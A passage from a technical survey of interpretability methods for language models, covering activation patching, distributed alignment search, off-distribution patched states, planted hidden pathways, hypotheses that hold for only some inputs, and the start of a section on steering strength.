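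They then changed only the loss, to a squared error that penalises any departure from each pair's total effect. Training from the same starting directions then gave effects a median of 3.0% away from the total effect, so the original loss accounts for most of the excess.

Two other explanations fit less well. The DAS effect exceeded the total effect even when only the noun's number changed. This counts against the explanation that the prompts differ in a second feature that lowers the whole-state effect, as when "senators" replaces "minister" and changes both the noun and its number. In the two-name version of the indirect object task, the excess persisted on new templates in all 13 cases tested, which counts against overfitting to the training prompts.

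A location inside the network can contribute much less than the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with the whole-state patch at each location in six models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At the movie review's verb in layer 10, the whole-state patch produced 9% of the total effect, while the learned direction produced 86%.

Much of this excess comes from attention. Patching along the learned direction can make the last word attend more to the patched word, even when patching the whole state leaves that attention unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the summed excess fell by 58%, while the summed effect of whole-state patching fell by only 10%.

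The squared error fixed the problem inside the network only when its target was the location's own whole-state effect. When the target was the total effect, it still overshot, because one location had to produce the effect of the entire input. The excess can also arise without training. Patching along the average difference between the two kinds of prompt gave 88% of the summed whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 93%, but patching along the bisector of these two directions gave 211%. The excess therefore depends on the direction, and the training objective determines which direction DAS finds.

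On rebuilt versions of the CausalGym tasks, nearly all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching consisted of effects that whole-state patching did not produce at the same places. DAS ranked first on CausalGym largely because its objective rewards the quantity that the benchmark measures, so the ranking doesn't show that DAS locates variables better.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect:

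1. **Measure the whole-state effect at the same location.** The location may matter only in combination with another, so also measure how much it adds when patched together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger value. Give it a confidence interval.
2. **Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect.** If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction. The excess by itself is no further evidence about the location.
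3. **Look for learned effects where the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero.** Such an effect is not evidence that the network uses the location.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. The table shows the results of the check for the movie review, with effects given as multiples of the total effect.

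| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Share removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last word, final layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |

"Cherished" at layer 10 seems to matter more than "sweet" at layer 2 if we look only at the learned effects, but the whole-state effects give the opposite order. The learned direction captures too little of the effect at "sweet" and produces too much at "cherished".

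The check compares two measured effects, so it doesn't rely on the linear approximation. This matters because at 4,894 of the locations inside the network, at least one trained direction exceeded the linear theory's predicted maximum. But the check requires prompt pairs that differ only in the variable under study. In the multiple-choice task, the whole-state patch transfers both the letter and the position, so it is the wrong reference for a subspace that should transfer only the position.

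### What a learned fraction can show

When patching a learned subspace produces 50% of the total effect, the interpretation depends on the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. If the whole-state patch produces 100%, the subspace captures only half of what the location contributes. It is misaligned, too narrow or unable to capture a nonlinear code, and a wider subspace may recover more. If the whole-state patch produces 10%, the subspace produces five times what the location contributes. Most of its effect is then excess, and the other 90% of the total effect still has to come from elsewhere.

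A direction can be wrong even if its effect matches that of the whole state. In the three-neuron network, the diagonal between the disconnected and dormant neurons has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it passes the check with a ratio of 1. We therefore also need evidence about which components write to a direction and read from it. Makelov and colleagues provide both for their direction in the residual stream. The S-Inhibition Heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention between the names.

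A large learned effect combined with a whole-state effect near zero is the hardest result to interpret. The network may not use the location for this variable at all, or the location may carry two real signals that cancel. The two effect sizes can't distinguish these cases. They do show that intervening there can change the behaviour, which may be enough for steering or editing, but not how much of the behaviour the unmodified network produces through that location.

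## Patched states the model would not produce itself

In the three-neuron network of the last section, one patch had the full effect because it gave the dormant neuron a value of 2, which no input produces. Other interventions can also create such off-distribution states. Later layers are trained only on states that actual inputs produce, so their response to other states may reveal little about how those layers normally work.

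A patched state that the model would not produce itself can distort a recovery fraction in two ways. Later components may fail to use correct information because the surrounding activations are abnormal, so a site that carries the whole effect appears to carry only part of it. Or the patched state may activate a pathway that natural inputs do not, so a site that normally contributes nothing appears to contribute.

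### How a patch leaves the natural states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a patched state as divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs of the intended kind produce. For example, if a patch is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, that set contains the states that real plural subjects produce.

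Patching individual coordinates can easily cause divergence. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that such mixtures always stay natural only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself a natural state. Correlated features violate this condition.

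Replacing a whole state avoids the problem at the patched position, but later layers also read other positions, which still encode the original prompt. Even so, Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between prompts tends to keep a model closer to its natural states than ablation does.

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to a state in Llama-3-8B
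- replacing a state in the same model with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned features
- patching along directions from a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) in a 7-billion-parameter model

In all three, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

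Requiring a patched state to match exactly a state that some prompt produces would be too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly. Prompts produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them almost never lands on another. A recovery fraction depends on how later layers respond to the difference between the patched state and the states that prompts produce.

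### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it. Suppose they use only the sign of a variable that is +1 on short prompts and +3 on long ones. Patching +1 into a long prompt creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign is the same, so the output doesn't change.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example is a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

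unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this vector to each B state. The last row of the table is an extra case, the average of the two A states.

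| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A₁ and A₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The natural A states and the altered B states both score 0.375 on average, so the recovery fraction is 100%. But the score for B₁ comes entirely from unit 3, which is 0 for every natural state. Without unit 3, the altered B states would average 0.125, a recovery fraction of 33%.

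The last row shows the opposite distortion. The average A state falls exactly on the thresholds of all three units, so it scores 0. If a researcher replaced a B state with this average, recovery would be 0%, and she might wrongly conclude that these four numbers don't encode the class.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking an effect by moving the altered state to the nearest point between natural A states and seeing whether the effect remains. For both altered states here, that point is the average, so both effects disappear, even though B₂'s effect used only unit 1. An effect that disappears under this check may therefore still have come from a normal pathway.

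A hidden pathway can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. Natural states lead to C only if the signal exceeds 1.25, but for the altered B₁ a signal of 0.75 is enough. Tests that use only signals below 0.75 would not reveal this side effect.

### Correct information in abnormal surroundings

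Noise can make later components fail. This probably happened in Zhang and Nanda's experiment with the S-Inhibition Heads, where recovery was only about half as high after noise as after word replacement. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a harmless backdoor that switches it from English to French after three particular Latin words. Their score is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

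They corrupted the Latin words either with noise or by substituting common English words, and then restored the clean state at the last position. At layer 3, restoring that state recovered 1% of the effect after noise and 47% after word substitution. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results for the two methods differed by no more than about 3 percentage points.

At layer 3, the patch worked much better among English words than among noise, and different endpoints don't explain the gap. The median score was about +5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 after noise and −2.4 after word substitution, so the two fractions correspond to patched scores of roughly −0.8 with noise and +1.3 with word substitution.

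Kulumba and colleagues propose that heads in layers 4 to 7 are still combining information from the trigger's positions, and that noise gives them meaningless input. They infer this from the recovery figures, but the model's output also supports it. After noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar text in six of ten test cases.

Noise also distorted the reverse experiment. Patching a corrupted state from a noisy run into the last position of a clean run removed more than 100% of the effect at every layer. A corrupted state from a run with English words removed about 95%.

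### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work through a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. It reports 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some without planted pathways for comparison.

The main tasks were subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are") and pronouns ("The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he"). In each planted configuration, Liu and Chen added 24 units that read the input of a later MLP layer. Each unit activates only when its input, measured along one direction, exceeds the highest value any test prompt produces. The units are therefore inactive on all these prompts and leave the model's answers unchanged, but a patch can activate them.

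After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted units. If the patch had produced the intended answer but the answer then flipped back, they counted the patch as a false success.

They then tested whether a researcher who didn't know about the pathways could find the false successes. One approach is to measure how far the patched state is from natural states at the same site. Their own approach, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tests the later layers:

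1. For every later MLP neuron at the final position, record the range of values it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.2%.
2. Repeat the patched run, but clamp each neuron to its range, layer by layer.
3. Compute how much of the answer's lead disappears, divided by the median lead on natural prompts.

If the lead is 3 points after the patch, 1 point after clamping, and typically 4 points on natural prompts, the result is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. Harmless divergence gives a result of zero because it doesn't affect the later neurons.

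The table shows how well each approach separates false successes from genuine ones. The score, as in the search for backup heads, is the probability that a randomly chosen false success ranks above a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Where the planted units write | Distance from nearby natural states | Clamping later neurons |
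|---|---|---|
| Directly to the output | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Into one existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Into 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Into 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 |

Using a patched state's distance from natural states to tell genuine successes from false ones is often worse than guessing, because many false successes are closer to natural states than genuine ones are. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can activate a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

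The high clamping scores in the first row partly result from the test's design. A planted unit that writes directly to the output is always zero in natural activity, so clamping switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that defines a false success. The last row is the hardest test, because each neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unusual. In that row, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but only to 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen.

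### Distance checks in current practice

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels a patch pernicious if the patched state is far from natural ones and the effect is at least 10% of the original difference. It scales distance by how much natural states vary in each direction, and counts anything above 2 as far. Under its formula, the root-mean-square distance of natural states from their average is the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 28 for 768 dimensions, so a threshold of 2 would count nearly all natural states as far. Liu and Chen tested a similar distance, and its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

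*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the length and direction of patched states with natural variation. As a control, it also intervenes at a neighbouring position. Those interventions moved the state about as far from natural states but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the results, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that responds only to changes at the position under study.

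### How a search finds hidden pathways

DAS searches for a direction that produces the target answer, so it can learn to use a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways of the first three kinds, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen.

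They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions with the most natural variation or the direction DAS had learned in the unmodified model. This was meant to exclude the model's own signal. The table compares its success on the pronoun task with and without planted pathways of the first three kinds.

| Model | Success without planted pathways | Success with planted pathways | Share of the latter that relied mainly on the pathways |
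|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.3% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.8% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.1% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 8–10% | almost 100% |

An effect that is nearly absent in the unmodified model thus becomes partial. Someone who saw only the 20% success rate might conclude that the remaining directions hold a weak copy of the variable.

### Keeping patched states natural

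Grant and colleagues add a loss term to DAS to keep patched states close to natural ones. The term penalises each patched state's distance from the average of natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training only on a version of this term reduced divergence along the relevant directions to 0.007, from 0.032 with ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

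Grant and colleagues accept that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. An average can also be a poor target, as in their small network, where the average A state scores 0.

Liu and Chen instead penalise unusual activity in later MLP layers. In GPT-2, on pronouns with the first three kinds of pathway, this lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, but it also cut the share of successes that came mainly from planted pathways from at least 98.5% to below 5%. The penalty didn't solve the problem for restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from the planted pathways.

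Other methods correct the state at the point where the researcher steers it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on natural states and uses it to move steered states back towards natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along a curved path fitted to natural states rather than along a straight line, which gives more natural outputs on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Researchers still need to test later layers after either correction, because distance from natural states at the patched site is a poor guide to false successes.

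### How often it happens in unmodified models

Grant and colleagues consider a divergence potentially pernicious unless later layers ignore it. To see how often such divergence causes false successes, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the unmodified models, and for three of them they added the indirect object task. They counted successes in which clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. The share was zero for whole-state patches, at most 0.2% for average differences and at most 0.8% for DAS.

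Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model. When it excluded one or four of the main directions instead of 32, about 30% of its successes on agreement in Qwen exceeded the threshold (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). All of these cases occurred at the final token after layer 20, where whole-state patches produced none. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without planted pathways, they can't confirm that the model never uses the mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS with one main direction excluded had 2,232 successes on the three tasks, and none exceeded the threshold. Success outside the expected subspace can therefore also mean that the variable occupies more directions than the researcher excluded.

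The low rates are reassuring only about false successes in which single neurons leave their natural range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of these, but at most 2.6% of false successes in which only the combination of activations was unusual. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention.

Liu and Chen counted a hidden pathway only if it supplied a full natural lead, which would be 4 points in the Mary-and-John example, so they would miss a pathway that supplied 2 of the 8 points. They also counted only patches that produced the intended answer, which excludes patches that fell short because later components failed. The 0.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often unnatural states make a full effect look partial.

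When a published result comes from patching whole states between matched prompts, readers have little reason to suspect a hidden pathway first. They have more reason to when a partial recovery comes from a noisy baseline, or when a search succeeds only after the researcher has excluded the directions that normally carry the variable. If a paper claims only that an intervention can control the behaviour, an unnatural pathway is no objection, as long as the control also holds in the contexts where people will use it.

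## Explanations that hold for only some inputs

Even when patched states are natural, an average recovery fraction of 50% may not describe any individual prompt pair, because the patch may work completely on some inputs and fail on others.

### Halfway on every input, or all the way on half

Suppose 100 prompt pairs each have a corrupted score of −4 and a clean score of +4. The table compares four possible denoising patches.

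| Effect of the patch | Average recovery | Standard deviation | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves every pair 40% of the way | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Moves every pair about 50% of the way | 50% | 5 points | about 50% |
| Moves every pair 60% of the way | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| Moves 50 pairs all the way and 50 not at all | 50% | 50 points | 50% |

The second and fourth patches have the same average recovery and flip about the same number of answers, so only the individual results distinguish them. A histogram of those results has one peak near 50% for the second patch and two peaks, at 0% and 100%, for the fourth.

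A hit-or-miss score such as interchange accuracy can't measure a uniform partial effect, as the first and third patches show. It also can't show differences in effect size once every pair is a hit. In the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 317 cases in which a learned direction and the whole-state patch both scored a hit on every pair, although the direction had the larger effect.

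*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that circuits tend to get their most extreme scores on prompts where the model's own behaviour is weakest. The histogram should therefore show raw points as well as fractions.

Reading the inputs with the worst results also helps. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for the indirect object circuit and found that the circuit fails to match the full model on a significant fraction of prompts. The worst failures involved romantic objects, such as "kiss" or "necklace".

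### What a useless patch would score

Interchange accuracy needs a baseline because a patch that does nothing can still score well. If the hypothesised algorithm predicts that the answer stays the same on 60 of 100 pairs, such a patch scores 60%.

If the expected answer is the same as the original one in 60 of 100 pairs, a patch that scores 80% may be right on all 60 of these pairs but only 20 of the other 40, which are the ones that test the hypothesis. It may also be right on all 40 and wrong on 20 of the 60. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately distinguishes these cases. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) avoids the problem by using only pairs whose expected answer differs from the original one.

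A patch's success is also uninformative if the expected answer is the one the model gave in the other run, because the patch can succeed by copying that answer without transferring the hypothesised variable. The most informative pairs have an expected answer that differs from the model's original answers in both runs.

Chance can also produce a partial score when there are few possible answers. In the task with two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues tested another hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object. It scored between 49% and 55% in every layer, close to the 50% that guessing gives, so the hypothesis was wrong in this task rather than right for half the inputs.

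### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, replace the single accuracy figure with a map of where a hypothesis succeeds. Their method has five steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Patch between every two inputs, in both directions.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input, and connect two inputs if both patches give the predicted answer.
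4. Search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, remove it, and repeat.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest fully connected group is computationally intractable in general, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected. They then use the classifier to test whether the boundary holds for inputs outside the search, since a group selected for its successes will look good on the data used to select it.

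They first tried this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate the formula "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are comparisons between tokens. They looked for the final answer inside the model and found an early location with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. The graph split into two groups, one where p and q were both true and one where at least one was false. Accuracy was high within each group and low between them.

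We would expect this if the location holds only r. A patch then combines the other input's r with the receiving input's own "p and q". The result is wrong only if the inputs differ on "p and q" and the other input's r is false. If each comparison is independently true half the time, this happens in 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16 of pairs, for an accuracy of 81%. A patch that does nothing would score 53%. The 78% therefore means that the location holds one of the values used to compute the answer, rather than a noisy copy of the answer. Li and colleagues made "p and q" a separate variable, repeated the procedure on it, and recovered the whole formula.

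Consistent groups also need a baseline. When p and q are both true, the answer is always "true", so a patch that does nothing gives the right answer for every pair in that group. Only the other group, where the answer depends on r, tests whether the location carries any information.

The same problem affects Li and colleagues' experiment on facts about cities. In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a subspace to carry a city's language and no other attribute. Its interchange accuracy was 14.3%, and only about 10% of pairs were connected. The search found an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an accuracy of about 98%. But exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a patch that does nothing would also score about 100%. They conclude that the subspace separates a few languages instead of representing language in general, but the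 98% is not evidence that it can transfer even those few.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) uses an earlier version of the graph method that guards against this by first removing inputs with too few successful patches that change the answer. In a BERT model, it found a fully consistent group of 98 examples out of 2,678. Even a group of 20 would be very unlikely in a random graph of that size with half of all possible connections. The hypothesis therefore describes something real, but this group covers less than 4% of the inputs.

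### Coverage and accuracy

If a hypothesis fits only some inputs, other hypotheses may fit the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, assign each input to one of several hypothesised algorithms. They argue that one can't tell from an accuracy of 70% alone whether a hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading.

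In one example, Pîslar and colleagues study GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. A layer might hold the first number, the sum of the first two, or another partial result. The three numbers could each be found separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the complete sum could be found. In the layers between, every partial result had intermediate accuracy, which they take to mean that the same layer holds different quantities for different inputs.

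They also include a trivial hypothesis, which treats the whole computation as one step, so it is always accurate but doesn't explain how the model works. They define a combined hypothesis's strength, or coverage, as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. Requiring higher accuracy usually leaves more inputs assigned to the trivial hypothesis. At accuracy thresholds of 90% and above, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses did.

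The clearest numbers come from a second task with 64 logical expressions. At 100% accuracy, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of hypotheses covered 75% and another 88%. At 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered all inputs.

These figures look less impressive when compared with the score of a patch that does nothing. One hypothesis is that the layer holds the truth value X. Exchanging X between two inputs changes the expected answer only if X differs (half of pairs) and the answer depends on X (half of inputs). A patch that does nothing therefore gives the expected answer on about 75% of pairs, only 5 points below the 80% threshold.

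Doing nothing is also 100% accurate on the 32 inputs where X is true, because exchanging X between them changes nothing. A second hypothesis, that the layer holds X after an optional "not", adds 16 of the other 32 inputs, and doing nothing is always right on those too. Together the two hypotheses cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%, which is exactly what Pîslar and colleagues report for combining them. The coverage figure therefore can't show that the layer carries either variable. The addition task is a better test, because exchanging the first number leaves the answer unchanged for only about 10% of pairs.

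### How language models retrieve entities

The most detailed example concerns a simple kind of question. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", how does a model answer "Who loves pie?" Earlier studies supported a positional account, in which the model works out that the question concerns the second group and retrieves the name stored there. But the strongest evidence came from prompts with only two or three groups. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested prompts with up to 20 groups and compared the account with two others:

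- **Lexical:** the model looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
- **Reflexive:** the model follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer word in the prompt.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't answer a question about who loves tea by searching for a name marked with "tea". But the state at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim".

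Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed prompt pairs for which each account predicts a different answer.

| | Groups, in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that receives the patch | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Prompt that supplies the patch | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They patched the whole state at the last word, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The patched model should answer "jam" if this state encodes "second group", "ale" if it encodes "Ann", and "pie" if it points to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

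"Pie" is also the answer to the other prompt, so the patch might have copied it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced that answer with a word that the receiving prompt doesn't contain, such as "cod". Patching at this layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier state therefore holds a pointer that needs its target in the prompt, and the later state holds the answer itself.

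The main experiment used nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two retrieval tasks, and two of them did ten. With 20 groups, the positional account predicted the answer well for the first and last groups, but only about 20% of the time for those in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the model had to retrieve the first word in a group, and the lexical one when it had to retrieve the last.

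Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one that the positional account predicted. The positional signal in the middle is therefore blurred rather than absent, and it weakens as the number of groups grows. Two groups have no middle and three have only one middle group, which helps explain why the earlier tests succeeded.

### Measuring the combined account

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms, following Pîslar and colleagues, but let all three act on the same input. Let P, L and R be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The logit for the answer in group i is

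Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = L] + w_ref × [i = R]

N is a bell curve centred on P, with a width σ that depends on P. Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights can differ between groups, so with 20 groups the formula has 44 fitted numbers.

For each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, they ran 150 patches on Gemma-2-2B and averaged the model's probabilities for each of the 20 possible answers. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and tested it on held-out ones. The table shows agreement, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions), so 1 is a perfect match. Each group had three words, and the columns show which of them the question asked for.

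| Account | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred positional mechanism alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact positional mechanism alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
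| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The exact positional account has an average agreement of 0.44, below the 0.50 from assigning equal probability to every group, so the 0.44 does not show that it explains nearly half of the behaviour. Blurring the position raises average agreement to 0.76, partly because the exact version puts all its probability on one group and scores very poorly when that group is wrong. Adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95.

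The 0.95 applies to averages over 150 patches. The formula predicts how often each group supplies the answer, but this doesn't mean it predicts 95% of individual answers.

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms point to the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the model so that the positional mechanism and the main alternative pointed to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. The model can therefore answer correctly even where its positional signal is weak.

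Li and colleagues' graph method found the same boundary without using the group's position. On a similar task with ten groups, the positional hypothesis connected only 24% of pairs in Gemma-2-2B. The consistent set was mainly questions about the first three groups and the last one. On new inputs from those four positions, interchange accuracy was 90%, while a patch that does nothing would score about 25% if the positions are equally common. A classifier selected inputs with 98% accuracy using the model's internal features instead of the position, so position is a good but incomplete guide to where the hypothesis holds.

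### Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms

A circuit can also mix mechanisms and still score well on faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* searched for one circuit on an equal mix of addition and entity-retrieval prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on retrieval, at least as good as the scores of circuits found for each task alone. Those circuits did poorly on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on retrieval and the retrieval circuit 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit mostly combined connections from both single-task circuits.

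A circuit can also work for only some variants of a single task. The study compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive sentences, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first entity scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

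Comparing which connections the circuits contain gives weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by sentence template, and that the groups shared almost no connections. The paper concludes that the model uses different circuits for different templates. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits that look different can do the same thing.

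Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with only one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most kinds of word recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablations had confirmed separate mechanisms, the same tests detected the difference.

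Testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the other is more informative than comparing the circuits' parts. If both circuits fail, that is good evidence that the mechanisms are different. If only one fails, the result is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap.

### Wrong, incomplete or limited in scope

A hypothesis with a partial score is wrong if it does no better than the baseline on pairs where it predicts a changed answer. A hypothesis that scores well above the baseline can also be wrong. In the logic task, the hypothesis that the location held the final answer scored 78%, but the variable r explained both its successes and its failures.

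A hypothesis is incomplete if its variable affects the answer but something else also affects the answer on the same inputs. The positional account is incomplete in this way for the middle groups, and blurring the position and adding two mechanisms accounts for most of what it missed there. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives another example from a multiple-choice task, where a learned subspace carries the position of the right option. Patching this subspace from prompts with digit labels into prompts with the original labels changed the answer as predicted on 92–96% of pairs. Patching it into prompts with digit labels did so on only 45–49%, although the model answered 95% of those prompts correctly without a patch. The subspace therefore holds the position for both kinds of prompt, but the model also relies on something else when the labels are digits.

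A hypothesis is correct with limited scope if a rule fixed in advance picks out the inputs it covers, and the hypothesis almost perfectly predicts how interventions change the model's answers on new inputs of that kind. The positional account comes close to meeting this standard for questions about the first and last few groups. But the rule has to include every condition that matters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the positional signal nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

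## How steering effects change with strength

A steering vector can also have a partial effect because it was applied too weakly. There is no natural strength at which to apply an averaged vector, so its effect at one strength doesn't show how much of the behaviour it can control.

### Two curves that meet at one dose

Suppose two vectors each produce 40% of the full change in behaviour at a dose of 5. A standard dose–response curve from pharmacology can describe both:

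effect = E × dⁿ / (dⁿ + mⁿ)

Here d is the dose, E is the level at which the curve flattens, m is the dose that produces half of E, and n sets how steeply the curve rises. For vector A, E is 40% and m is 1. For vector B, E is 100% and m is 5.53. For both vectors, n is 4.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
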